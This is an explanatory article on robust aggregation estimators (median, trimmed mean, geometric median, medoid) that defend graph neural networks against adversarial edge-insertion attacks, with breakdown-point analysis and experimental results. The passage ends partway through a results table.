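# Robust aggregation estimators for message passing in graph neural networks

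## Message passing and attacks on edges

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as papers joined by citations or bank accounts joined by payments. It computes a vector for each node by combining the node's own data with its neighbors' data, usually through some form of average. Averages are sensitive to outliers, and in many networks an outsider can add an outlier by creating a link. Robust aggregation estimators replace the average to keep a few false links from changing the model's output. Most of them come from robust statistics, which deals with partly corrupted data.

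Nearly all of the research concerns node classification. In a citation network, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation link, each node's feature vector records which words the paper contains, and the classes are topics. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave their model the words and links of every paper and the topics of 20 papers per class, and had it predict the topics of others. It reached 81.5% accuracy on the Cora citation network, compared with 55.1% for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that used the words but not the links. The links help because papers tend to cite papers on the same topic, which is called homophily.

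*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes how message passing is now used in many fields, including recommendation, drug discovery and fraud detection. In fraud detection, the people who control some of the nodes have a motive to add false links.

### One layer of message passing

A GNN works in layers, and every layer updates every node's vector. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, write the general form as

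$$\mathbf{h}_v^{(l)} = \sigma\Big[\mathrm{AGG}\big\{\big(a_{vu},\ \mathbf{h}_u^{(l-1)}\mathbf{W}^{(l)}\big) : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\big\}\Big].$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $l$, and $\mathbf{h}_v^{(0)}$ is the node's feature vector. The neighborhood $\mathcal{N}(v)$ consists of $v$ and its direct neighbors. The matrix $\mathbf{W}^{(l)}$ contains the layer's learned weights, and the product $\mathbf{h}_u^{(l-1)}\mathbf{W}^{(l)}$ is the message from $u$. The weight of the edge between $v$ and $u$ is $a_{vu}$. The aggregation AGG combines all the messages into one vector, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that sets negative entries to zero.

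The neighbors of a node have no natural order, so AGG must give the same result whatever order they are listed in. Both the sum and the median have this property, so one can replace a sum with a median without changing the rest of the model.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling uses a sum. They state the layer for all nodes at once:

$$\mathbf{H}^{(l)} = \sigma\big(\tilde{\mathbf{D}}^{-1/2}\tilde{\mathbf{A}}\tilde{\mathbf{D}}^{-1/2}\mathbf{H}^{(l-1)}\mathbf{W}^{(l)}\big).$$

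The rows of $\mathbf{H}^{(l)}$ are the node vectors. The adjacency matrix $\mathbf{A}$ has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere, and $\tilde{\mathbf{A}} = \mathbf{A} + \mathbf{I}$ adds a link from each node to itself. $\tilde{\mathbf{D}}$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry for node $v$ is $d_v = |\mathcal{N}(v)|$, the number of neighbors plus one. For a single node the formula reduces to

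$$\mathbf{h}_v^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\ \mathbf{h}_u^{(l-1)}\mathbf{W}^{(l)}\Big).$$

The GCN aggregation is a weighted sum whose weights depend only on node degrees. Much of the literature calls it a weighted mean, which is slightly imprecise because the weights need not add up to one. The usual GCN has two layers, so a prediction draws on nodes up to two links away. A final step turns each node's final vector into class probabilities.

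What happens when an attacker adds an edge? Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, write the attacked aggregate as the old sum plus one more sum over the inserted neighbors $\tilde{u}$:

$$\mathbf{a}_v = \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} w_{uv}\,\mathbf{h}_u + \sum_{\tilde{u} \in \tilde{\mathcal{N}}(v)} w_{\tilde{u}v}\,\mathbf{h}_{\tilde{u}}.$$

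They aggregate first and then multiply by $\mathbf{W}$, which gives the same result for a sum. Each weight $w$ is positive, so the aggregate moves in proportion to the inserted vector, and the formula does not limit how far it moves.

For example, a target has three neighbors, and all four nodes have $d = 4$, so every message has weight 0.25. The attacker links the target to a node that had a single neighbor. This raises the target's $d$ to 5 and the new neighbor's from 2 to 3. The target's own message now has weight 0.20, the three old neighbors' messages have about 0.22 each, and the new neighbor's has $1/\sqrt{15}$, about 0.26. The new neighbor's message has the largest weight because the GCN formula gives more weight to nodes with few links. If the four genuine messages all equal 1 in some coordinate, a new message of −3.4 is enough to make the sum negative.

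An edge attack does not change node features, so the attacker can only choose among the messages that other nodes in the graph already produce.

### Attack settings

An edge attack is an optimization problem. The attacker looks for a changed adjacency matrix $\tilde{\mathbf{A}}$ that makes the model $f_\theta$ as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\tilde{\mathbf{A}}}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{\mathbf{A}}, \mathbf{X}), \mathbf{y}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde{\mathbf{A}} - \mathbf{A}\|_0 \le 2\Delta.$$

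$\mathbf{X}$ holds the node features, $\mathbf{y}$ the true classes, and $\theta$ the model's learned weights. The function $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ measures the error that the attacker wants to increase, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts changed matrix entries. Since an undirected edge fills two entries, the limit of $2\Delta$ lets the attacker change up to $\Delta$ edges, and $\Delta$ is called the budget.

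An evasion attack changes the edges after the model has trained on the clean graph, so $\theta$ stays fixed. A poisoning attack changes the edges before training, which is harder for the attacker, who has to anticipate the $\theta$ that training on the corrupted graph will produce. Poisoning is the natural setting for a citation network, where the nodes to classify are already present during training.

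A local attack aims at the prediction for one chosen node, while a global attack tries to lower accuracy over the whole test set with one shared budget of edge changes. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) states global budgets as a share of all edges and local budgets as a share of the target's degree. A 5% global budget on a graph with 5,069 edges is therefore 253 edges, and a 70% local budget for a target with ten neighbors is seven. Some earlier work also required the attacked graph to keep nearly the same degree distribution, to make the changes hard to notice. Mujkanovic and colleagues dropped this requirement, partly because it barely hinders attacks.

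In a transfer attack, the attacker computes changes to the graph using another model, usually an undefended GCN, and then applies them to the defended one. An adaptive attack uses the defended model itself, with full knowledge of its parameters and of the defense. Both give only an upper bound on robustness, since a better search might have found a more damaging graph. Weak attacks therefore overstate a defense's robustness, and Mujkanovic and colleagues found that most of the defenses they tested looked far better under transfer attacks than under adaptive ones.

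The MLP baseline ignores edges, so attacks on edges don't affect its accuracy. If a GNN's accuracy under attack falls below the MLP's, the operator would do better to use the MLP.

### Four attack algorithms

The number of possible edge changes grows with the square of the number of nodes, and the number of combinations of changes grows far faster, so attackers rely on approximations.

- Nettack is a local attack. It works on a simplified GCN without the nonlinear function and repeatedly makes the single change that most favors a wrong class. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, introduced it.
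- Metattack is a global poisoning attack. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, treat the graph as a setting of the training procedure, differentiate through the entire training run, and flip edges one at a time.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Xu, Chen and colleagues gave it in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019), replaces each yes-or-no edge flip by a probability. It improves the probabilities by gradient steps, scales them back to the budget after each step, and samples an actual graph at the end.
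- PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent), from Geisler and colleagues, does the same on a random block of candidate edges, keeping the promising ones and redrawing the rest. This saves enough memory to run global attacks on graphs with millions of nodes.

In 2018 Zügner and colleagues let Nettack make a number of changes to edges and word features equal to the target's degree plus two, then retrained the GCN on each altered graph. The share of targets that the GCN classified correctly fell from 90% to 1% on Cora ML and from 88% to 2% on Citeseer. With the same budget on Cora ML, adding edges to random nodes of other classes left 61% of targets correctly classified, so the damage depends heavily on which nodes the attacker picks. Changing only some of the target's neighbors, and not the target itself, left 67% correctly classified.

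Metattack followed a year later with a global attack, which lowers accuracy across the whole graph rather than on chosen nodes. With 5% of the edges changed on Citeseer, the GCN did worse than a logistic regression on the node features alone, a simpler version of the MLP baseline.

Attacks on edges can damage the weights a model learns as well as shift the averages it computes over a node's neighbors. Zügner and Günnemann used Metattack to alter a quarter of Cora ML's edges, then trained models on the clean and altered graphs and tested each on both. Weights trained on the clean graph were 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the altered one. Weights trained on the altered graph classified only about half the nodes correctly, even on the clean graph. Metattack had chosen the edges to disrupt training, and they had little effect on a model that was already trained. An aggregation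 that limits how far a few messages can move a node's vector directly counters evasion attacks, which change the graph after training. It helps against poisoning attacks, which change the graph before training, only if it also keeps the model from learning bad weights, and limiting the effect of a few messages doesn't guarantee that.

### The test graphs

Most of the evidence on robust aggregation comes from two small citation networks, Cora ML and Citeseer. Papers differ in which graph they call Cora ML. Mujkanovic and colleagues use the name for a graph of the size that Chen and colleagues list under plain Cora, while Zügner and colleagues use it for a somewhat larger and denser graph. All figures below refer to the largest connected component of each graph.

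| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (in some papers "Cora ML") | 2,485 | 5,069 | 7 | 4.1 |
| Cora ML (the larger version) | 2,810 | 7,981 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 6 | 3.5 |

About 80% of the edges in the smaller Cora graph join papers of the same class, as do about 74% in Citeseer. The low node degrees matter more for robust aggregation, because an estimator typically has only four or five genuine inputs when it has to separate true messages from false ones.

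### What a single edge can do

A model can appear more robust than it is if an approximate attack misses changes that would alter its predictions. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem for single-edge changes by testing all of them. They trained a two-layer GCN and held it fixed. For every node in the graph, they inserted or deleted each possible edge at that node, one at a time, and recorded whether the predicted class changed.

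The best single edge insertion changed the prediction for 79.57% of nodes on Cora and 84.66% on Citeseer, while the best single deletion changed it for 14.26% and 13.77%. Allowing either kind of change gave exactly the same figures as insertion alone, so an insertion could flip every node that a deletion could. Even well-connected nodes in uniform surroundings could be flipped. The predicted class of one Cora node of degree 12 changed although every node within two links of it shared its class.

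These percentages need some care because they count changed predictions over all nodes, including those the GCN had already misclassified. One edge is also a large budget on a graph like this, about a quarter of the average node's degree. Geisler and colleagues gave PR-BCD a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, which restricted the targets to nodes with at least four neighbors. The attack succeeded on 38% of these targets on Cora ML and 42% on Citeseer.

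Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) report similar numbers in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. They tested several attacks that could each change one edge per target, and the best evasion attack changed a carefully tuned GCN's predictions for about 32% of the targets on Cora and 35% on Citeseer. Each run used 50 correctly classified targets, including the ten of highest degree, and the attacks were computed on a separate model. Each of these choices should lower the success rate, and they report that the selection of targets alone can change results profoundly. The exhaustive figure is therefore a better guide to the worst case, while the benchmark better indicates what an attacker can achieve without access to the model.

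Inserting edges has a much larger effect than deleting them, partly because there are more possible insertions. A Cora node with four neighbors offers four deletions and 2,480 insertions. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the way messages are summed. Deleting an edge removes an existing message, so the shift can be no larger than that message's share, whereas an inserted message can lie as far from the others as any node in the graph allows. They therefore analyzed only inserted neighbors and treated them as outliers among the genuine ones, which led them to draw both their measure of robustness and their proposed remedies from robust statistics.

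The emphasis on inserted edges is consistent with Metattack's results on Cora ML, where about 80% of its changes were insertions, most of them between nodes of different classes. But robust aggregation is less suited to deletions, because an aggregation function can reduce the weight of a suspicious message but cannot recover one whose edge the attacker has deleted. This may be why Mujkanovic and colleagues found deletions disproportionately useful against several defended models.

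## The breakdown point and maximum bias

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can move its result arbitrarily far. In a message-passing layer, the inputs are the messages in a neighborhood, and the corrupted ones arrive over false edges. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to Frank Hampel's work around 1970 and the finite-sample version to David Donoho and Peter Huber in the early 1980s. The finite-sample version is relevant here because a neighborhood is a very small sample.

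### Replacing inputs and adding inputs

The finite-sample breakdown point comes in two versions, and papers on graph neural networks use both. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, let the attacker pick $m$ of the $n$ inputs and change them at will:

$$\epsilon^*_{\text{rep}}(t, \mathbf{X}) = \min_{1 \le m \le n}\Big\{\frac{m}{n} \ :\ \sup_{\tilde{\mathbf{X}}} \|t(\mathbf{X}) - t(\tilde{\mathbf{X}})\| = \infty\Big\}.$$

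Here $t$ is the estimator, $\mathbf{X}$ is the set of clean inputs, and $\tilde{\mathbf{X}}$ ranges over all sets that differ from $\mathbf{X}$ in at most $m$ inputs. An infinite supremum (sup) means the shift has no upper limit.

Chen and colleagues leave the $n$ clean inputs alone and let the attacker add a set $\mathbf{Y}$ of $m$ more:

$$\epsilon^*_{\text{add}}(t, \mathbf{X}) = \min_{m \ge 1}\Big\{\frac{m}{n+m} \ :\ \sup_{|\mathbf{Y}| = m} \|t(\mathbf{X} \cup \mathbf{Y}) - t(\mathbf{X})\| = \infty\Big\}.$$

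Adding messages is closer to what an edge attacker does than replacing them. An inserted edge brings in a new message and leaves the genuine ones in place, whereas replacing a message requires deleting one edge and inserting another.

Replacing $m$ of $n$ inputs amounts to adding $m$ inputs to the $n - m$ that remain. Serfling (2009), in *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points*, used this to show that the addition and replacement breakdown points approach the same limit as $n$ grows, so the choice between them hardly matters for large samples. With four or five inputs, they still differ noticeably.

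### An example with five messages

Suppose that a node receives five clean messages, a typical neighborhood size in Cora, and that their values in one coordinate are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The mean and the median are both 1.0. The attacker now adds outliers at 10.

| Outliers added at 10 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 3.57 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 4.38 | 1.15 |
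| 4 | 5.00 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 5.50 | 5.60 |

One outlier is enough to break the mean. If $\bar{x}$ is the mean of $n$ clean messages and the attacker adds a message $y$, the new mean is $(n\bar{x} + y)/(n+1)$, which differs from the old one by

$$\frac{y - \bar{x}}{n+1}.$$

The attacker can shift the mean by any distance $L$ by setting $y = \bar{x} + (n+1)L$. Because $L$ can be arbitrarily large, the addition breakdown point of the mean is $1/(n+1)$, the lowest possible value. The same holds for the GCN's weighted sum.

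The median, by contrast, stays between 0.8 and 1.2 with up to four outliers, wherever they are, because the middle of the sorted list still falls among the clean messages. With five, it lies halfway between 1.2 and the nearest outlier, so an attacker can move it as far as they like. If the outliers were at 1,000, the first five medians in the table would be the same and the last would be 500.6.

The median's addition breakdown point is therefore 5/10, or one half. Under replacement it is 3/5, because changing the two lowest messages to 10 raises the median only to 1.2, but changing three raises it to 10. Some texts, such as the MIT course notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), report the largest share that an estimator withstands instead of the smallest share that breaks it, which would make the replacement figure here 2/5.

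An attacker who can also delete edges still needs $n$ edge changes to break the median. After $k$ deletions, $n - k$ clean messages remain, and breaking the median takes $n - k$ outliers. For example, deleting the two lowest messages and adding three outliers at 10 gives a median of 5.6, the same as adding five outliers. Deletions can still damage a prediction in ways that the breakdown point does not measure.

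### Why one half is the ceiling

The median cannot withstand a corrupted majority, and neither can any other translation equivariant estimator. An estimator $t$ is translation equivariant if adding the same vector $\mathbf{v}$ to every input adds $\mathbf{v}$ to the result: $t(\mathbf{X} + \mathbf{v}) = t(\mathbf{X}) + \mathbf{v}$. The mean also has this property.

The proof uses an attacker who adds a shifted copy of the clean data. In the example, the attacker adds 100.8, 100.9, 101.0, 101.1 and 101.2. The estimator then receives two clusters that are identical except for their location, and the genuine one cannot be identified from the values alone.

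Suppose that $n$ added inputs can never move the estimate from $t(\mathbf{X})$ by more than some finite distance $B$. Let $\mathbf{Z} = \mathbf{X} \cup (\mathbf{X} + \mathbf{v})$. This is $\mathbf{X}$ with $n$ added inputs, so $t(\mathbf{Z})$ lies within $B$ of $t(\mathbf{X})$. The translated set $\mathbf{Z} - \mathbf{v} = (\mathbf{X} - \mathbf{v}) \cup \mathbf{X}$ is also $\mathbf{X}$ with $n$ added inputs, so $t(\mathbf{Z} - \mathbf{v})$ lies within $B$ of $t(\mathbf{X})$ too. By translation equivariance, $t(\mathbf{Z} - \mathbf{v}) = t(\mathbf{Z}) - \mathbf{v}$. The points $t(\mathbf{Z})$ and $t(\mathbf{Z}) - \mathbf{v}$ are therefore at most $2B$ apart, so $\|\mathbf{v}\| \le 2B$. But the attacker can choose a longer $\mathbf{v}$, which contradicts the assumption.

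Rousseeuw (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, dates the bound to a 1982 paper by Donoho. Donoho and Huber published finite-sample calculations the following year. Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw (1991) treat the replacement version in *Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices*. The upper bound there is $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is slightly more than one half for odd $n$, so the five-message median can reach 3/5.

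The translation equivariance condition excludes trivial estimators. A function that always returns zero never breaks down, and neither does one that clips its output to a fixed range, but that doesn't make either accurate.

The proof also assumes that no input is known to be trustworthy, which is not quite true in a graph neural network. In the first layer, an edge attack leaves the node's own message unchanged, so an aggregation that returned only this message would be translation equivariant and no edge attack could break it. It would also ignore the graph, much like the MLP baseline. The upper bound on the breakdown point therefore applies to estimators that treat all messages alike, including the medians below.

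### Maximum bias

The breakdown point concerns outliers of unlimited size. Messages in an actual graph are finite, so no edge attack can move even a mean infinitely far. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge this and use the breakdown point as a worst-case analysis, but they also show that finite outliers can still do serious harm. In one neighborhood attacked with Nettack, about 25% outliers pushed the GCN's aggregate outside the convex hull of the clean messages, which contains every possible average of them.

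Maximum bias measures how far the estimate can move before it breaks down. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, defines the breakdown point through it, for replaced inputs. The version for added inputs is

$$b(m; \mathbf{X}, t) = \sup_{|\mathbf{Y}| = m} \|t(\mathbf{X} \cup \mathbf{Y}) - t(\mathbf{X})\|.$$

For the median of the five messages, the maximum bias is 0.05 with one added outlier, 0.10 with two, 0.15 with three and 0.20 with four. With five it is infinite, and the breakdown point gives only this threshold, not the smaller increases before it.

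For a node whose clean messages are −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, the median is again 1.0 and its breakdown point is again one half, but a single outlier can shift the median by 1.0 and four can shift it by 4.0, twenty times as far as in the original example. The median is less stable when the clean messages are more spread out, and the breakdown point does not measure this spread. Loh calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion" for the related reason that it does not depend on the distribution of the data.

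For large samples one can replace the count $m$ by a share $\epsilon$ and draw a curve. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean messages and $H$ is any distribution that the attacker chooses, the maximum bias curve is

$$B(\epsilon) = \sup_{H} \big\| t(\mathcal{D}) - t\big((1-\epsilon)\mathcal{D} + \epsilon H\big) \big\|.$$

The median's bias is largest when all the outliers are on one side. The median of the mixture is then the clean value below which a share $\frac{1}{2(1-\epsilon)}$ of the clean data lies. For clean data from a standard normal distribution, the maximum bias is 0.14 standard deviations at 10% corruption, 0.43 at 25%, 0.97 at 40% and 2.06 at 49%. An attacker can therefore shift the median by about one standard deviation while staying well below the breakdown point.

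Estimators with the same breakdown point can have quite different maximum bias curves. In *Maxbias Curves of Robust Location Estimators based on Subranges*, Croux and Haesbroeck compared three estimators that all break down at 25%. The trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values before averaging, had a curve close to the median's, while the other two did noticeably worse near the breakdown point. Huber proved in 1964 that no translation-equivariant estimator has a lower maximum bias than the median for normal data, as Martin and Zamar (1993) recount in *Efficiency-Constrained Bias-Robust Estimation of Location*. They add that the median's efficiency on clean normal data is only $2/\pi$, so a median of 100 values is about as precise as a mean of 64.

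Moderate outliers can do more damage than very distant ones. One of the estimators that Croux and Haesbroeck studied is the midpoint of the shortest interval that contains a given share of the data, such as half. If two outliers at 10 are added to the five messages, the shortest interval with four of the seven values runs from 0.8 to 1.1 or from 0.9 to 1.2, so the midpoint is 0.95 or 1.05. If the two outliers are at 1.3 instead, the shortest interval runs from 1.1 to 1.3 and the midpoint rises to 1.2. Since an edge attacker cannot invent messages, moderate outliers may also be a more realistic threat.

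Corruption can also reach a node indirectly. An attack on a node's neighbors changes the messages they send in the second layer, so several messages may shift a little without any becoming an outlier. Rousseeuw notes that if no input moves by more than $\delta$, the median moves by at most $\delta$. The ordinary mean has the same property, so a robust estimator offers no particular advantage against many small shifts.

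### Three medians for vectors

Messages are vectors, and vectors have no natural sorted order. Three extensions of the median are common in work on robust aggregation.

- The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each coordinate separately.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs: $\arg\min_{\mathbf{y} \in \mathbb{R}^d} \sum_j \|\mathbf{x}_j - \mathbf{y}\|$. It is also known as the spatial median or the $L_1$ median, as *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) mentions.
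- The medoid minimizes the same total distance, but $\mathbf{y}$ must be one of the inputs.

They can give quite different answers, for example on the three two-dimensional messages (0, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 3). The last column of the table shows the result of rotating the messages by 45 degrees, computing the estimate and rotating it back.

| Estimator | Result | Result via rotation |
|---|---|---|
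| Mean | (1.67, 1.33) | (1.67, 1.33) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Geometric median | (1.45, 1.57) | (1.45, 1.57) |
| Medoid | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |

The geometric median and the medoid depend only on distances, which a rotation preserves, so they rotate with the data. The coordinate-wise median depends on the choice of axes and can lie outside the convex hull of its inputs. For example, the coordinate-wise median of the messages (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is the zero vector, which is outside their convex hull because the coordinates of every weighted average of these messages add up to one.

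All three have an addition breakdown point of one half. For the coordinate-wise median, this follows from the one-dimensional case, since each coordinate stays within the range of its clean values as long as most messages are clean.

For the geometric median, it helps to imagine that every message pulls on the estimate with the same force, however far away it is. At the minimum the pulls cancel. If the estimate were far outside the clean cluster, all the clean messages would pull it back in nearly the same direction, and a smaller number of corrupted messages could not balance them. *Sharp Concentration Bounds for Bundle-Valued Statistics on Manifolds* (2026) turns this into an explicit limit. If a share $\alpha > 1/2$ of the inputs lies within distance $r$ of a point $\mathbf{m}$, then the geometric median lies within

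$$\frac{r}{2\alpha - 1}$$

of $\mathbf{m}$. The limit is safe but loose. With four outliers added to the five messages, $\alpha$ is 5/9 and $r$ is 0.2, which gives 1.8, while the true maximum bias is 0.2.

The medoid needs a separate argument, because the attacker's own messages are among the candidates. Suppose the clean messages are at most $d$ apart and the attacker has added $m < n$ messages. An inserted message at distance $D$ from some clean message is also far from the other clean ones, which adds at least $nD - (n-1)d$ to its total distance. By the triangle inequality, the clean message's total can exceed the inserted message's distances to the other outliers by at most $mD + (n-1)d$. The inserted message can therefore win only if

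$$D \le \frac{2(n-1)d}{n-m}.$$

A distant outlier never becomes the medoid, although one close to the clean messages can. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) proves that medians have a replacement breakdown point of $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$ in very general spaces, including discrete ones.

One might also want an estimator to be affine equivariant, so that stretching or shearing the data changes the estimate in the same way. None of these three medians has this property in more than one dimension, and requiring it can limit the breakdown point. Davies and Gather show that for some data sets in $k$ dimensions, no affine-equivariant estimator can have a breakdown point above $1/(k+1)$. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, constructed an affine-equivariant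 median whose breakdown point is at least $1/(k+1)$ and reaches up to 1/3 for symmetric data. In a hidden layer with 64 coordinates, the guaranteed breakdown point would be 1/65, or about 1.5%.

### Weighted messages

So far each message has counted once, but GCN messages have weights. The geometric median and the medoid extend to this case if one multiplies each distance by the weight $a_j$ of its message, so that the objective becomes $\sum_j a_j \|\mathbf{x}_j - \mathbf{y}\|$. A message then pulls with force $a_j$, and the attacker needs half of the total weight instead of half of the messages. The estimate cannot move arbitrarily far as long as

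$$\sum_{j\ \text{corrupted}} a_j \ <\ \sum_{j\ \text{clean}} a_j.$$

Geisler and colleagues state the same condition for their weighted estimator.

With GCN weights, the number of false edges an attacker needs can be well below the number of clean messages. Suppose a target has three neighbors with 24 links each, so that $d = 25$ for each neighbor. The attacker connects the target to two nodes that each had a single neighbor, which raises $d$ from 4 to 6 for the target and from 2 to 3 for each new neighbor. The target's own message now has weight 0.17 and those of its three genuine neighbors have 0.08 each, for a clean total of 0.41. The two false messages have 0.24 each, or 0.47 together, so they outweigh the four clean ones. With equal weights, the attacker would have needed four false messages.

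## Median and trimmed-mean aggregation

Chen and colleagues traced the GCN's fragility in their single-edge tests to its weighted sum, so they replaced the sum with estimators that have a higher breakdown point. MedianGCN takes the median of the messages and TrimmedGCN takes a trimmed mean, while the rest of the network stays the same. Luana Ruiz and colleagues had already used medians in the activation functions of graph neural networks in 2019.

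Both estimators treat each coordinate of the messages separately. Let $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ be the sorted values of one coordinate across the $n$ messages that a node receives, including any false ones. The median is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values:

$$a_v = \begin{cases} x_{((n+1)/2)} & n \text{ odd} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(x_{(n/2)} + x_{(n/2+1)}\big) & n \text{ even.} \end{cases}$$

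The trimmed mean drops a share $\alpha$ of the values at each end, with $0 < \alpha < 0.5$, and averages the rest:

$$a_v = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n-k} x_{(j)}, \qquad k = \lfloor \alpha n \rfloor.$$

The median has a breakdown point of 1/2. The trimmed mean breaks down once more than $k$ outliers lie on one side, so its breakdown point is $(\lfloor \alpha n \rfloor + 1)/n$, where $n$ is the total number of messages after the attack.

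Adding one outlier at 10 to the five clean messages from before (0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2) gives six values, so $k = 1$ when $\alpha = 0.2$. The trimmed mean drops 0.8 and 10 and averages the other four, giving 1.05, the same as the median. With two outliers at 10, $k$ is still 1, so one of them stays in the average and the result rises to 2.84. The breakdown point in this neighborhood is therefore 2/7.

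With $\alpha = 0.2$ and four or fewer messages, $k$ rounds down to zero and the trimmed mean is just the mean. A node with two neighbors and one false edge has four messages, including its own, so an attacker can move its aggregate arbitrarily far with a single outlier. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) report in *GUARD* that 36% of the nodes in Cora and 63% in PubMed, a larger citation network, have at most two neighbors.

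Chen and colleagues used the trimmed mean with $\alpha = 0.45$ in their experiments. For neighborhoods of up to ten messages, this is identical to the median, because trimming leaves only the middle one or two values. The two first differ at 11 messages, where the trimmed mean averages three values. The average neighborhood in Cora has about five messages, so the median and trimmed-mean networks compute the same aggregate at most nodes, and their results should be similar.

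### Information that the median loses

A coordinate-wise median can combine values from different neighbors into a vector that resembles none of them. For example, the messages (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have a median of zero, which lies outside their convex hull. The median always lies in the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the messages, but that box can be much larger than the hull. If an attacker adds two false messages at (1, 1, 1), each coordinate has the values 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the median moves to (1, 1, 1), the opposite corner of the box. The attacker controls only two of the five messages, which is below the breakdown point. With two coordinates, the median always stays inside the hull of the messages, but the hidden layers in these experiments had 64 coordinates.

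Chen and colleagues' formula aggregates before it multiplies by the weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$. This order also matters, although it wouldn't with a sum. Suppose $\mathbf{W}$ adds up the three coordinates. Multiplying first turns each of the three original messages into 1, so their median is 1. Aggregating first gives the zero vector, which $\mathbf{W}$ maps to 0.

Taken literally, the formula applies the median to the raw word vectors in the first layer. A word would then count fully only if more than half of the papers in the neighborhood contained it, and most words would disappear. MedianGCN is highly accurate on clean graphs, so it probably doesn't lose this much information in practice. Multiplying by $\mathbf{W}$ before taking the median would avoid the problem.

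Neither formula includes edge weights. This is a drawback in graphs whose edges have meaningful weights, such as payment amounts, because a large payment counts no more than a small one. In an unweighted citation network, however, dropping the GCN's degree-based weights helps the defender, because attackers exploit the extra weight the GCN gives to nodes with few links, while MedianGCN counts all neighbors equally. Li and colleagues show that in a one-layer GCN, the gradient that guides an attacker's choice of new neighbor $u$ contains the factor $1/\sqrt{d_u}$. When they ran three attacks on many different targets, the 50 most popular attacker nodes accounted for nearly 90% of the selections on Cora and 80% on PubMed, and most of the frequently chosen nodes had at most two links.

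During training, the gradient of a median in each coordinate reaches only the message that supplied the middle value, or is split equally between the two middle messages when the number of messages is even. Small changes to the other messages don't affect the output, so the network learns nothing from them in that coordinate. The trimmed mean divides the gradient equally among the values it keeps. With five messages and $\alpha = 0.2$, three of them receive a third each.

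The lack of edge weights also complicates gradient-based attacks. PGD and PR-BCD need fractional edges, but an edge in MedianGCN is either present or absent, so an attacker would first have to create a weighted version of the median.

Sorting takes roughly $n \log n$ steps per coordinate, while a sum takes $n$, but the difference is negligible for five messages. Memory can be a bigger problem. A GCN can aggregate with one sparse matrix multiplication, whereas a median needs all of a node's messages at once. In Li and colleagues' tests on a 24 GB GPU, MedianGCN ran out of memory on arXiv, a citation graph with 169,343 nodes, and on Reddit, a social graph with 232,965 nodes.

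### The original experiments

Chen and colleagues tested both networks on Cora, the larger Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed. They trained on 10% of the nodes, used another 10% for validation, and averaged over five runs. All models had two layers. The baselines were the ordinary GCN and three defenses:

- RobustGCN represents nodes as Gaussian distributions and gives less weight to uncertain ones.
- GCN-Jaccard deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features before training.
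- SimPGCN balances the graph's links against similarity between node features.

The Nettack attack changed one to five edges for each of 1,000 randomly chosen test nodes after training. The direct attack changed edges at the target node, and the indirect attack changed other edges nearby. Chen and colleagues combined the results for the five budgets into one score, $\sum_{q=1}^{5} q\,p_q$, where $p_q$ is the accuracy with $q$ changed edges. The maximum score is 15, so the table divides each score by 15 to give an average accuracy in percent, weighted toward the larger budgets.

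| Graph | Setting | GCN | RobustGCN | GCN-Jaccard | SimPGCN | TrimmedGCN | MedianGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Clean | 86.6 | 86.3 | 85.9 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 87.0 |
| | Direct | 13.7 | 18.6 | 25.9 | 14.1 | 30.0 | 30.6 |
| | Indirect | 63.3 | 67.4 | 71.9 | 75.1 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| Cora-ML | Clean | 86.0 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 86.1 |
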